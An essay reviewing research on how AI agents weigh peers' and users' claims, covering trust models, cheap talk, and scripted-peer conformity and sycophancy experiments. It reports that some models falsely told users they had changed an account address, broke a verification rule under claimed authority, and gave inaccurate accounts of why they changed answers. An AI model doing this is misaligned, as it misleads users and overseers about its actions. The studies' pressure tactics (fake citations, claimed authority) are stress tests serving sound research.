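The uniform prior gives a peer with no record an expected reliability of one half, so the agent should ignore that peer's report on a two-option question. An operator who knows that a certain model usually gets such questions right can do better by setting the starting counts to reflect this, so that the first report from a new copy of the model gets a sensible weight.

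Peers can also change, so Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor, which reduces the weight of old observations each time a new one arrives. A peer with 20 right answers followed by five wrong ones scores 78% on a plain count, but 38% with a factor of 0.8. Forgetting also reduces the weight of old errors, so ten more right answers would raise that peer's score to 81%.

Computer scientists built many systems of this kind for software agents long before language models. In *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), for example, agents estimate one another's trustworthiness from past interactions and can use third parties' reports while allowing for inaccuracies in them. The systems' main weakness is that a peer can behave well to gain trust and then exploit it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings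 through honest sales and by rating each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) analyses when someone benefits from building credibility with accurate information and when they benefit from exploiting it. The better the reputation, the more there is to gain from a single betrayal. *TrustGuard*, by Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, points out that a malicious peer can also alternate between building a reputation and exploiting it, which a simple average handles badly. Its remedy combines current behaviour, past behaviour and recent change, and penalises a sudden decline more than it rewards an improvement. This increases the penalty for betrayal but gives no warning of the first betrayal, because a peer waiting to betray has the same record as an honest one.

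### Learning reliability from what a peer says

Hearers often aren't told which of a source's past answers were right. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) distinguishes two ways to update trust in a source. In outcome-based updating, the hearer uses known results. In expectation-based updating, the hearer judges the source by how well its claims fit what the hearer already believes, so a coherence check rates the source as well as the claim.

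*Belief Expansion, Contextual Fit and the Reliability of Information Sources* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2005) makes acceptance of new information depend on both its fit with existing beliefs and the reliability of its source. In the basic model, a source is either perfectly reliable or no better than a coin toss, and the hearer doesn't know which. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in a claim A and thinks there is a 60% chance that a peer is reliable. It then expects the peer to be right 80% of the time. If the peer contradicts A, the agent's confidence in A falls to 69%, and its confidence that the peer is reliable falls to 23%. If the peer agrees, its confidence that the peer is reliable rises to 73%.

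People do something similar. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave participants expected or surprising claims from sources of high or low standing, such as a nurse or a drug addict recommending valium for a severe cough. Participants lowered their opinion of a source that made an unexpected claim, and they gave more weight to claims from sources that seemed more reliable.

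This is reasonable if the hearer's beliefs are mostly right, but a hearer that is confidently wrong loses trust in any peer that corrects it. If the same peer now contradicts the agent on a second question, where the agent is again 90% sure, the agent's confidence falls only to 85%. A peer that shares the agent's mistakes gains credit for agreeing with it. In a team where every agent runs on the same model, the agent could end up trusting the peers it can learn least from.

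In Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model, a source's reliability can range from always right to always wrong, so a hearer can come to treat a source's claims as evidence that the opposite is true. Collins and colleagues note that simulated societies of such hearers typically polarise, with each camp taking the other's testimony as further reason to disagree.

The benefits of expectation-based updating also look small. When Hahn and colleagues gave simulated hearers ten reports from a source of unknown reliability, those who kept revising their trust were about as accurate as those who left it fixed at two thirds. Neither group could recognise a source that was consistently wrong, because a hearer who starts out with some trust treats consistent false reports as confirming one another.

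### Speakers with other interests

So far, a peer's errors have been unrelated to its goals. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a speaker who knows the truth but wants the hearer to act on something slightly different. Economists call a speaker's messages cheap talk when they cost nothing to send and the hearer can't verify them.

Suppose a seller's agent knows the quality of a used machine on a scale from 0 to 1. The buyer's agent wants to estimate it exactly, and the seller's agent wants the estimate to be higher than the truth by some amount b. If the buyer's agent believed exact figures, the seller's agent would inflate them. The buyer's agent would expect this and adjust the figures downwards, which would give the seller's agent a reason to inflate them further. Exact reports therefore can't remain believable.

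Vague reports can be credible. With b at 0.12, the seller's agent can credibly say "low" when quality is below 0.26 and "high" when it is above. The buyer's agent then estimates quality at the middle of the reported range, 0.13 or 0.63. A seller's agent whose machine has quality 0.26 would like an estimate of 0.38, which is halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Below 0.26 it does better by saying "low" and above 0.26 by saying "high", so it gains nothing by lying.

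The more the two sides' interests differ, the less the speaker can convey. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) calculate that the speaker can distinguish at most seven ranges when this difference, b, is 0.01, four when it is 0.04 and three when it is 0.08. Once b reaches a quarter of the scale, only one range is left and the message carries no information. These limits don't apply to a claim that the hearer can check, such as a proof in Lean.

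Hasani Balyani and colleagues also put eight language models in the speaker's position. The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the most informative stable arrangement would allow. They mostly stated the true value plus b, so a hearer who knows b can subtract it to recover the true value. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made little difference. But when the researchers told them how many ranges the theory allows, the reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages. These models could evidently be strategically vague, but they did not do this unprompted. It would be risky to count on a model trained to sell to reveal as much.

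### Vigilance in a whole group

A rule that serves one hearer well could still be bad for a group, for example if everyone ends up consulting the same few sources. In *From Individual Trust to Collective Knowledge*, Pozzi simulated groups of 5, 50 and 100 agents solving 100 problems, with 100 rounds per problem. An agent could keep its current belief, adopt another agent's, or investigate the problem itself, with a fixed chance of success that varied between agents. It became more likely to repeat choices it had given credit to before.

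Pozzi's vigilance setting controls how closely agents' trust in other agents follows those agents' accuracy. With no vigilance, credulous agents trust every agent they consult, right or wrong, and sceptical agents trust none. At full vigilance, both trust only accurate sources. The table gives the average share of agents with a correct belief late in each problem, in groups of 100 with stable membership.

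| Starting disposition | No vigilance | Full vigilance |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| Sceptical | 0.61 | 0.86 |

Credulous groups did worse as they grew, falling from 0.64 with five agents to 0.24 with 100, because the reliable agents spent their turns consulting others and investigated less. With full vigilance, reliable agents mostly investigated and the less reliable ones learned from them. Sceptical groups had less to gain, since their reliable agents were already working alone.

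Vigilance helped credulous groups less when each agent had a 5% chance of being replaced each round, because newcomers have no track record. In large sceptical groups with the same turnover, full vigilance gave 0.74 and half vigilance gave 0.79. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that a group can be too vigilant. However, Pozzi found that vigilance harmed the most reliable agents in large, changing groups, because it led them to rely more on others and investigate less.

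The simulated agents remember every source perfectly and can check whether it was right without any effort. Teams of language model agents seldom have either advantage, and their turnover is much higher than 5% because copies disappear after each job.

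## Experiments with scripted peers

An agent that knows nothing about its peers' records can still check their claims against its own knowledge of the question. Most experiments on conformity in language models test how well an agent does this when several peers contradict it. The experimenters decide the simulated peers' answers in advance, as Asch did with his confederates, and put those answers into the model's input.

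### How the experiments work

In Qu and colleagues' version, the model answers a multiple-choice question and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. It then reads that other people have shared their initial answers, followed by six lines, each with a first name and a remark such as "I am leaning toward (D)." It answers again with its first answer still in view. Other experimenters ask the question without peers in one session and with peers in another, so the model never sees its earlier answer.

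Real peers would err on different questions, and each one's answer might depend on the answers before it. A script removes this variation, so an experimenter can change one detail, such as the size of the majority, and attribute any difference in the results to that change. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani argue in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) that scripting loses little realism for the model, because other agents' messages always reach it as text and a scripted answer looks the same as a live one.

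Scripted peers seldom give reasons, so the model usually has no argument to examine. They also don't respond to the model or to one another. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* that influence needs such feedback to grow into a cascade.

Scripted peers usually have no track record, so it is hard to say what the model should do. Even a confident model should switch its answer when enough independent and fairly reliable peers disagree with it. A model that yields to six wrong peers may therefore be making a reasonable bet, which fails because the experimenter has made all six wrong. A better test is whether the model yields more often to peers who are right than to peers who are wrong. The messages look alike in both cases, so the model can only do this by checking the claims against its own knowledge of the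 subject. As a result, the design tests coherence checking more than the ability to judge sources.

### Two studies that set up the field

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, introduced BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions from a collection of hard reasoning problems. They tested 11 models, and each model answered after six peers. The peers all gave the correct answer in one condition and all gave a wrong one in another. The table shows five of the models, from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, with their sizes in billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

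| Model | Beneficial revision | Harmful revision | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7% | 95.3% | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.1% | 28.9% | 0.71 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 32.3% | 35.3% | −0.08 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 12.0% | 9.2% | 0.15 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 29.0% | 10.0% | 0.73 |

The last column applies the discrimination formula to the two rates, using harmful revision as a proxy for F. These values are rough, especially for Qwen2-7B, which nearly always yielded. Llama3.1-70B had the lowest rate of harmful revision, but it also rejected most corrections, so it was mainly harder to persuade. Qwen2-72B gave up three times as many correct answers but was better at telling true claims from false ones.

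Two further conditions gave the peers a history. In one, they answered several earlier questions correctly and the last one wrongly, and in the other they answered the earlier questions wrongly and the last one correctly. Nobody told the model which answers were right. Weng and colleagues averaged the results for the largest model in each of five series. After a good history, wrong peers led the models to miss 31.3% of the questions they had answered correctly alone, compared with 23.5% for wrong peers with no history. After a bad history, the models missed 47.2% of these questions, even though the peers now gave the correct answer. Weng and colleagues infer that models learn distrust more readily than trust, but several rounds of wrong answers may simply have confused them.

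The models' explanations of why they conformed were unreliable. Weng and colleagues asked two models about cases in which they had conformed to their peers. Llama3-70B's explanations mentioned the peers' influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B's did so in 7 of 260.

Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, studied which peer answers persuade a model to change its own. They mostly used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and chose a single peer's answer from the model's own ranking of the options. The model changed 48% of its answers when the peer gave the option it ranked second most likely, and 29% when the peer gave the one it ranked least likely. Even the second most likely option changed only 9% of its answers on school science questions, compared with 58% on graduate-level ones. GPT-4o mini was in effect checking whether the peer's answer was coherent with its own beliefs,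 a check that plausible errors tend to pass.

Cho and colleagues counted every change of answer, whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one. Weng and colleagues separated the two kinds of change but did not compare their strength. Qu and colleagues set out to make that comparison.

### Correct and incorrect majorities

Qu and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 questions from seven datasets, including logic puzzles, science questions and common misconceptions. The six peers either all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split, with three giving the correct answer and three each giving a different wrong one.

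| Model | Harmful revision, split peers | Harmful revision, all wrong | Beneficial revision, split peers | Beneficial revision, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Compared with split peers, unanimous wrong peers raised harmful revision by 47.3 percentage points, while unanimous correct peers raised beneficial revision by only 18.8. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

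The models varied widely around these averages. Qwen2.5-7B followed almost any unanimous group. Google's Gemma-2-9B rarely changed its answers, and stayed wrong on 95% of its mistakes when six peers gave it the correct answer. Mistral-7B abandoned half of its correct answers even when the peers were split, so much of its harmful revision looks like general instability. Results varied less between datasets, where the rate of harmful revision under unanimous wrong peers ranged from 56% to 71%.

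Qu and colleagues warn that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which may limit how much correct peers can help. The peers also gave no reasons that might have shown the model its mistake. Another comparison in the study avoids the problem of difficulty by using only questions that the models first got wrong. On these, the models switched to the peers' answer 52.7% of the time when it was correct and 56.8% of the time when it was a different wrong answer. The models evidently could not tell correct answers from wrong ones on questions they couldn't answer alone.

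The comparison also depends on its baseline of split peers. Half of these peers gave the correct answer, which would have helped models keep correct answers and fix wrong ones. Unanimous wrong peers therefore look more harmful, and unanimous correct peers less helpful, than they would against a baseline with no peers.

### How much of the effect needs a peer

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, measured a baseline without peers. They used the same pool of questions and six models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, including the four above. When they only asked a model to double-check its answer, the rate of harmful revision was 10.3% and that of beneficial revision was 7.6%. They then inserted six lines that asserted an answer and varied who seemed to assert it.

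| Who asserts the answer | Harmful revision | Beneficial revision | Approximate d' | Approximate c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 66.5% | 63.1% | −0.09 | −0.38 |
| "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% | 55.5% | −0.05 | −0.16 |
| Named people who sound fairly sure | 66.8% | 63.4% | −0.09 | −0.39 |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 78.4% | −0.03 | −0.80 |

The models abandoned two thirds of their correct answers when shown a wrong answer attributed to no one, and they abandoned fewer when it was attributed to people identified by number. Much of what earlier experimenters measured as conformity may therefore be a response to seeing an answer in the input, regardless of who gave it.

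Models in this experiment were about as easy to correct as to mislead. Compared with a request to double-check, numbered people raised harmful revision by 47.1 points and beneficial revision by 47.9. The two studies differ in other ways, but one difference should have made models easier to mislead here, because Hu and Qu always pushed the wrong answer that the model found most plausible. Much of the asymmetry that Qu and colleagues reported is probably due to their baseline.

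Discrimination is close to zero in every row. The expert panel made models much more likely to concede, whether the answer was true or false.

The models did respond to some signs that a claim was worthless. Harmful revision fell to 15.2% when the lines asserted an option that did not exist. In a test with two of the models, it was 98.7% when the lines were attributed to "an expert" and 52.0% when the same lines were attributed to an unrelated random string. Even in the random-string case, the two models gave up about half of their correct answers.

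In the same two models, six identical lines with no speaker overturned 74.7% of correct answers, while six differently named speakers overturned 62.7%. Under probability theory, the six speakers should have counted for more, because copies add no evidence.

### When the model knows how accurate its peers are

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tests nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It states how accurate each source is, so it is clear what a model ought to do. In the medical task, the model plays a clinician choosing between two diagnoses. It sees a symptom that points to the right one 66.7% of the time, then the opinions of one to three clinicians who are also each right 66.7% of the time. Bayes' rule therefore gives the symptom and each opinion the same weight, which the researchers set at 1.

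When the evidence favoured one option, the models picked it at least 85% of the time. In the medical task and in an investment task where all the evidence was 70% accurate, they gave every source too little weight. In a legal task with evidence that was only 55% accurate, they weighted their own evidence at 0.81 and other people's opinions at more than 1.55. The researchers attribute this to uncertainty, but each level of accuracy was tested on a different subject, so something about the legal task could also explain it.

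### Group identity and allies

Soffer and colleagues tested whether it matters which group the peers belong to. They used 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and nine tasks that ranged from a text version of Asch's line comparison to logic puzzles. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly alone, then asked them again in a new session with seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. With no mention of groups, the models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time.

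This is far below the 62.9% in Qu and colleagues' study. Soffer and colleagues' study included larger models, but the gap also appears in the two models that both studies tested, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With Qu and colleagues' prompts, they gave up 95.5% and 79.6% of their correct answers, while neither conformed more than 16.9% of the time with Soffer and colleagues' prompts. In Soffer and colleagues' study, the models also did not see an earlier answer of their own, their instructions told them to be precise and confident, and a switch to a third answer did not count as conformity. Neither study shows which of these differences matters most. But conformity clearly depends on the prompt as well as the model, so it is safer to compare conditions within a study than rates between studies.

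Soffer and colleagues then added a sentence assigning the model to a group, and labelled each peer as a member of the same group or a different one. Some group labels were arbitrary colours, and others accurately described the model.

| Groups | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI systems and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
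| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Presenting the peers as the model's own group raised conformity by about 3.5 points on average. In a comparable 1990 experiment on people by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, conformity rose from 32% to 58%. Models discounted the other group more than they favoured their own, especially when the groups were meaningless colours. The exception was human majorities, for which the drop in conformity from 13.3% to 11.8% was not statistically significant. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to defer to people may keep models from discounting human opinions, or that models assume unlabelled participants are human anyway.

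In another condition, one of the seven peers was an ally who gave the correct answer. A single dissenter greatly reduced conformity among Asch's participants. Without group labels, the ally made no significant difference to the models' average conformity, and five of the 12 models conformed more. With labels, an ally from the majority's group again changed little. Conformity rose to 21.4% when the majority was from the model's own group and the ally from the other, and fell to 5.2% when the groups were reversed. In a mixed team, a correct objection from an outsider could therefore make an agent more likely to adopt its own group's error.

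Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering halved conformity to 6.7% in the condition without labels and removed most of the group effects. Soffer and colleagues tested only majorities that gave wrong answers, so their results can't show whether a model that discounts another group also rejects its correct answers. It probably does, at least for groups labelled blue and green, because a colour carries no information about accuracy.

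### Which cues move models most

Models generally conform more to larger majorities. Hussain and Nielbo, for example, found more conformity to four wrong peers than to one on all three of their datasets. Peers can also influence a model without taking a position. When all six peers in Qu and colleagues' experiment said they were unsure, the four models changed 25.3% of their answers, and their confidence fell by almost three points out of ten.

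Studies disagree about whether a single dissenter reduces conformity. Hussain and Nielbo found that one correct dissenter did, whereas Soffer and colleagues found no effect on average. In BenchForm, a single dissenter made Qwen2-72B more likely to follow peers who had earned its trust. Model size may explain part of the disagreement. In Soffer and colleagues' study, all four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed less when there was one correct dissenter, while the smaller models mostly kept following the wrong peers until the correct dissenters approached a majority.

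The evidence on labels is also mixed. Qu and colleagues gave one of the six peers a title such as "team leader". When the peers disagreed with each other, the title raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered beneficial revision from 32.7% to 30.4%. When the peers were unanimous, it raised either rate by only two or three points. They conclude that agreement matters more than authority, while *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that a group's credibility label matters more than its size. The two findings may be compatible, since a job title on one peer is a much weaker signal than a description of the whole group as experts. Soffer and colleagues found a similarly strong effect: describing the model and a wrong majority as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" raised conformity from 13.3% to 23.5%.

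Qu and colleagues also increased the number of peers with titles from one to five. Models became about 30 points more likely to switch to those peers' answer when it was correct, and about 28 points more likely when it was wrong. However, all the peers without titles gave the opposing answer, so each new title also moved one peer to the titled side, and the test cannot separate the effect of authority from that of the number of peers who agreed. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports no consistent effect of authority. Eight models complied with a stated norm 80 to 88% of the time, whether it came from an executive or from a few people's casual remarks. Following a norm may well differ from accepting a factual claim, because a norm can be worth following whoever mentions it.

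Much of the apparent disagreement about confidence arises because studies use the word for different things. Cho and colleagues found that models more readily follow peers they perceive as confident, but the peers expressed no confidence. The study measured perceived confidence as the probability that the model gave to the peer's answer before hearing from the peer. Hussain and Nielbo varied what the peers said, and found that peers were less persuasive when they asserted certainty than when they stated the answer plainly. A model could show both patterns by favouring answers it already finds plausible and discounting peers who assert certainty.

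Findings conflict on how confident models are after they give way. When Qu and colleagues asked models how confident they were, their reported confidence fell slightly on average. Hu and Qu measured the probability that a model assigned to its new, wrong answer, which averaged 0.92. A coordinating agent that relied on such probabilities would have little warning that another agent had just abandoned a correct answer.

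Scripts omit reasons more often than any other cue. On factual questions, Cho and colleagues' model changed 30% of its answers when each peer gave a reason, compared with 21 or 22% when peers gave none. With reasons, the model was also less influenced by how many peers were on each side. Reasons may also help a model tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In another of their experiments, five copies of the model answered hard questions, saw one another's real answers and revised their own. When the peers gave reasons, were presented as having graduate degrees and were listed with those who disagreed first, more answers changed, and the share of questions on which all five agreed on the correct answer rose from 18% to 29%. The five reached unanimity about as often as before, so a larger share of their unanimous answers must have been correct. Cho and colleagues made all three changes at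 once, but only the reasons gave the model information about the question.

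## Diagnostic tests of why capable models give way

Tests with scripted peers measure how often a model gives up a correct answer, but they seldom show why. The model may be unable to tell which speakers deserve trust, it may be unable to tell whether a claim is right, or it may be able to do both and still give way. These explanations call for different remedies. A model that cannot judge a claim needs more knowledge or some way to check, and a warning would only make it harder to persuade. A model that detects the error but agrees anyway might only need to act on what it detects.

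Most of the relevant tests use pressure from a human user, so their results may not apply equally to pressure from peer agents.

### Judging a speaker's motives

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models discount advice from speakers with something to gain. In their simplest experiment, two copies of a model estimated how many more circles of one colour than the other there were in pictures of blue and yellow circles. One copy, the adviser, had easier pictures with the same answers. The other made a guess, saw a number and could revise its guess. The number was either the adviser's advice, which could be strategic, especially when the two competed for a reward, or the adviser's actual answer, which the guesser had "spied" on. Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved further towards spied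 answers than towards advice, and further when the players shared rewards than when they competed.

Reasoning step by step made the models move further in every condition, usually more than 60% of the way. People moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards spied answers. Wu and colleagues see the models' larger moves as a sign of too much trust, but the adviser had the easier pictures, so a large move towards its real answer seems sensible.

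Their next experiment used Kerem Oktar and colleagues' model of a rational hearer, in which the speaker weighs two rewards:

joint reward = λ × (hearer's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (pure self-interest) to 1 (pure altruism). Wu and colleagues gave language models recommendations about finance, property and medicine from 16 speakers, one for each combination of four relationships to the hearer, such as friend or stranger, and four incentive sizes. Each language model rated the recommended option and, in separate sessions, the speakers' trustworthiness and incentives. They fed the trust and incentive ratings into the rational model and compared its predictions with the language models' ratings of the options.

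| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The larger models without built-in reasoning did best. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did well when it was the one receiving the recommendation (0.79) but not when it advised a user who had received it (−0.14).

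A high correlation means that a model distinguishes between speakers much as the rational model would. It doesn't measure the overall level of trust, because a model that believed every speaker a little too much would have the same correlation. It also doesn't show that the model's views of the speakers are accurate, because the rational model uses those same views as inputs.

The ability largely disappeared on real advertising. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three models to rate the product, the value of the deal to the channel and the channel's trustworthiness. Correlations with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. They were generally higher for short segments than for long ones, which suggests that irrelevant detail distracts the models. However, six of the 24 correlations in that comparison are zero to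 at least 14 decimal places, probably because the fit failed, so I consider the comparison weak evidence.

Part of the drop may come from the test itself. Every channel was taking money from a sponsor, so incentives may have varied little between segments, which would weaken any correlation with them. Wu and colleagues also had no human ratings for comparison in this test.

Adding a sentence that asked the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, particularly the channel's intentions and incentives, raised correlations in all 12 combinations of model and prompt. The increase was significant in eight, but the highest correlation was still only 0.31. An instruction that made the models equally sceptical of every advert would have lowered the ratings without raising the correlations. The added sentence therefore seems to have helped the models tell speakers apart, which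 most warnings do not do.

### Claimed expertise

A speaker's competence is harder to judge when the only evidence is the speaker's own word. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice exam questions to seven open models of about 7 billion parameters each, after a user's statement that a certain wrong option was right. The models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average, including on questions they could not have answered anyway. When the user also claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert, no model's rate changed by more than 4.4 percentage points between levels. The activations of Llama 3.1 8B (the numbers it computes as it processes text) were also nearly the same for all three levels.

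It is reasonable to ignore a claim of expertise, since anyone can claim to be a professor. But the models also ignored claims to be a beginner, which people rarely have a reason to make falsely. Results differ with larger models and different wording. Hu and Qu's panel of professors made small models much more willing to concede, and claimed expertise had the same effect on most of the models in the next study.

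### Users who are right and users who are wrong

The simplest reason a model accepts a false claim is that it doesn't know the answer. Soffer and colleagues found that models tended to conform more on tasks that other models found harder (average rank correlation 0.48). The six models that could solve at least 70% of the questions on their own conformed only 10.4% of the time.

*BASIL* (2025) points out that the statements researchers use to induce sycophancy may contain real evidence, so changing an answer in response can be rational.

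Basta and colleagues pressured seven models from four companies to change their answers, both when the answers were right and when they were wrong. They drew questions from law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics, asked each one four times, and kept only those that a model answered the same way every time. A scripted user then pushed for a different answer without giving a reason, using the same words whether that answer was right or wrong. In one version the user only disagreed, sometimes mentioning an occupation. In others the user claimed expertise, repeated the answer up to five times, or named a textbook. As a control, they asked the model only to double-check its answer.

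| Model | Yields to plain disagreement: user wrong | User right | Yields to a citation: user wrong | User right | d', plain | d', citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 2.8% | 39.5% | 14.0% | 69.7% | 1.63 | 1.58 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.0% | 46.0% | 14.0% | 66.7% | 1.64 | 1.50 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.7% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 86.4% | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 55.5% | 83.9% | 80.7% | 90.5% | 0.85 | 0.44 |
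| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.3% | 79.1% | 97.3% | 92.7% | 0.68 | −0.45 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.0% | 85.9% | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.8% | 99.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% | too near the ceiling | too near the ceiling |

OpenAI's two GPT-6 models had a d' between 1.5 and 1.8 under every kind of pressure, and no other model reached 0.9. On corrections alone, the GPT-6 models would seem the worst of the seven, because they rejected more than half of the correct answers that users offered without support.

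The GPT-6 figures are the best evidence so far that a model can judge a bare claim by going back to the question. They are not conclusive, because a model may abandon wrong answers more readily than right ones, even if it had given both consistently. Qu and colleagues checked for this by also pressing models towards a second wrong answer, but Basta and colleagues did not.

Llama 3.3 70B gave way in 96 to 100% of conversations regardless of who was right, yet it changed only 4% of its correct answers when asked to double-check. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, its judgements of speakers' motives matched the rational model at 0.88. It could evidently reason about whom to trust when asked, but did not apply that reasoning when a user pushed back.

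Llama 3.3 70B doesn't give way in every setting. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), it agreed with a user's false belief on trivia questions only 3.5% of the time. The user stated the belief once, before the model had answered. Most of Basta's users rejected an answer and then asked the model to change it, so a model might comply because it treats the message as an instruction. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama also yielded every time to users who wrongly repeated that the answer was something else, without asking for a change.

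### Citations and stronger wording

Naming a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to concede (the exceptions were Ministral 3B and Llama) and reduced discrimination in DeepSeek and all three Ministral models. Users who were right cited standard textbooks, such as Hull's *Options, Futures and Other Derivatives*, while users who were wrong cited books that did not exist. The drop in discrimination is therefore surprising, since a model that recognised the real books could have used them to tell the two groups apart. DeepSeek instead conceded more often when the textbook was invented (97.3%) than when it was real (92.7%).

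Stronger wording made little difference. Four human raters scored how much pressure each statement applied, and only Ministral 14B conceded more as the score rose. The GPT-6 models conceded less, which resembles Hussain and Nielbo's finding that peers who assert certainty persuade less. Models that gave way mostly did so at the first challenge.

Basta and colleagues also asked each model afterwards whether the user's message had changed its answer. Most models usually answered yes. Ministral 8B denied it in 30.5% of the cases where an unsupported challenge had made it drop a correct answer, so its explanations would be unreliable evidence of why it changed its answer. These rates are approximate because human coders agreed only moderately on how to classify the explanations.

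### The same pressure applied to actions

In a second study, Basta and colleagues had the same models handle customer support for an invented company. Users asked to change the email address on an account, which the policy allowed only if the system reported a valid verification code. The users then applied similar kinds of pressure, whether or not the code was valid.

Five models never made the change without valid verification in 960 conversations each, and they made it in at least 98% of the conversations where the code was valid. One of them was Llama, so a model that gave up almost every correct answer could still follow a rule without exception. GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek and Ministral 14B also gave up some correct answers and never broke the policy.

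The small Ministral models did worse. Ministral 3B broke the policy in 58 of the 672 conversations included in the main analysis. In 45 of these the user had claimed authority, and such claims succeeded 36% of the time. Ministral 8B seldom broke the policy but refused about half of the verified users, and in 20% of the verified conversations it falsely told the user that it had changed the address. A coordinating agent that received such a report from a helper agent would have no reason to doubt it.

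The task was much easier than judging an answer, because the system prompt told the models exactly what counted as evidence and described the verification report as authoritative. They did not have to decide whether the user was honest, because a trusted system had already done so. This suggests that clear rules and a reliable check can protect an agent's actions even when its answers are easy to sway, though the study used only one kind of request. It is little evidence that agents are protected when an action depends on a disputed fact, such as paying an invoice because another agent reports that the goods arrived.

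### An instruction to revise only on evidence

Basta and colleagues wrote an instruction based on vigilance. It told the model to treat insistence, claimed status and reports of agreement as reasons to re-check an answer but not to change it. The model was to change its answer only if an argument or evidence held up when it reworked the problem, and to ask for reasons if the user gave none. The researchers compared this instruction with no instruction and with a short warning not to simply agree with the user. The table shows some of the results.

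| Model and pressure | Instruction | Yields when user is wrong | Yields when user is right | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, claimed expertise | none | 6.7% | 60.8% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| | warning | 4.0% | 48.6% | 1.68 | 0.88 |
| | evidence | 0.7% | 31.9% | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, claimed expertise | none | 97.3% | 98.6% | unreliable | unreliable |
| | warning | 78.7% | 96.5% | 0.98 | −1.28 |
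| | evidence | 10.7% | 38.0% | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, citation | none | 96.0% | 98.0% | unreliable | unreliable |
| | warning | 89.3% | 94.3% | 0.33 | −1.39 |
| | evidence | 70.0% | 96.5% | 1.25 | −1.14 |

When users claimed expertise, the evidence instruction cut Llama's acceptance of false claims from 97.3% to 10.7%, but Llama also rejected most of the correct claims. It distinguished correct claims from false ones no better than it did with the short warning, so the instruction had only made it less likely to accept claims of either kind.

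GPT-6 Luna also gave way less often, and its d' fell by 0.37 under plain disagreement. With claimed expertise, the instruction prevented 6 errors for every 100 wrong challenges and caused 29 for every 100 right ones. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the instruction helps only when users are wrong in more than about 83% of disagreements. Ministral 3B hardly responded to the instruction. Its d' under claimed expertise fell from 0.84 to 0.33, but this drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

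Discrimination improved over both comparisons only for Llama under citation pressure. Llama accepted far fewer claims backed by invented textbooks and nearly as many backed by real ones. It may have recognised the real titles once the instruction drew its attention to evidence, or it may have reworked the problems. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the real textbooks always accompanied the right answers.

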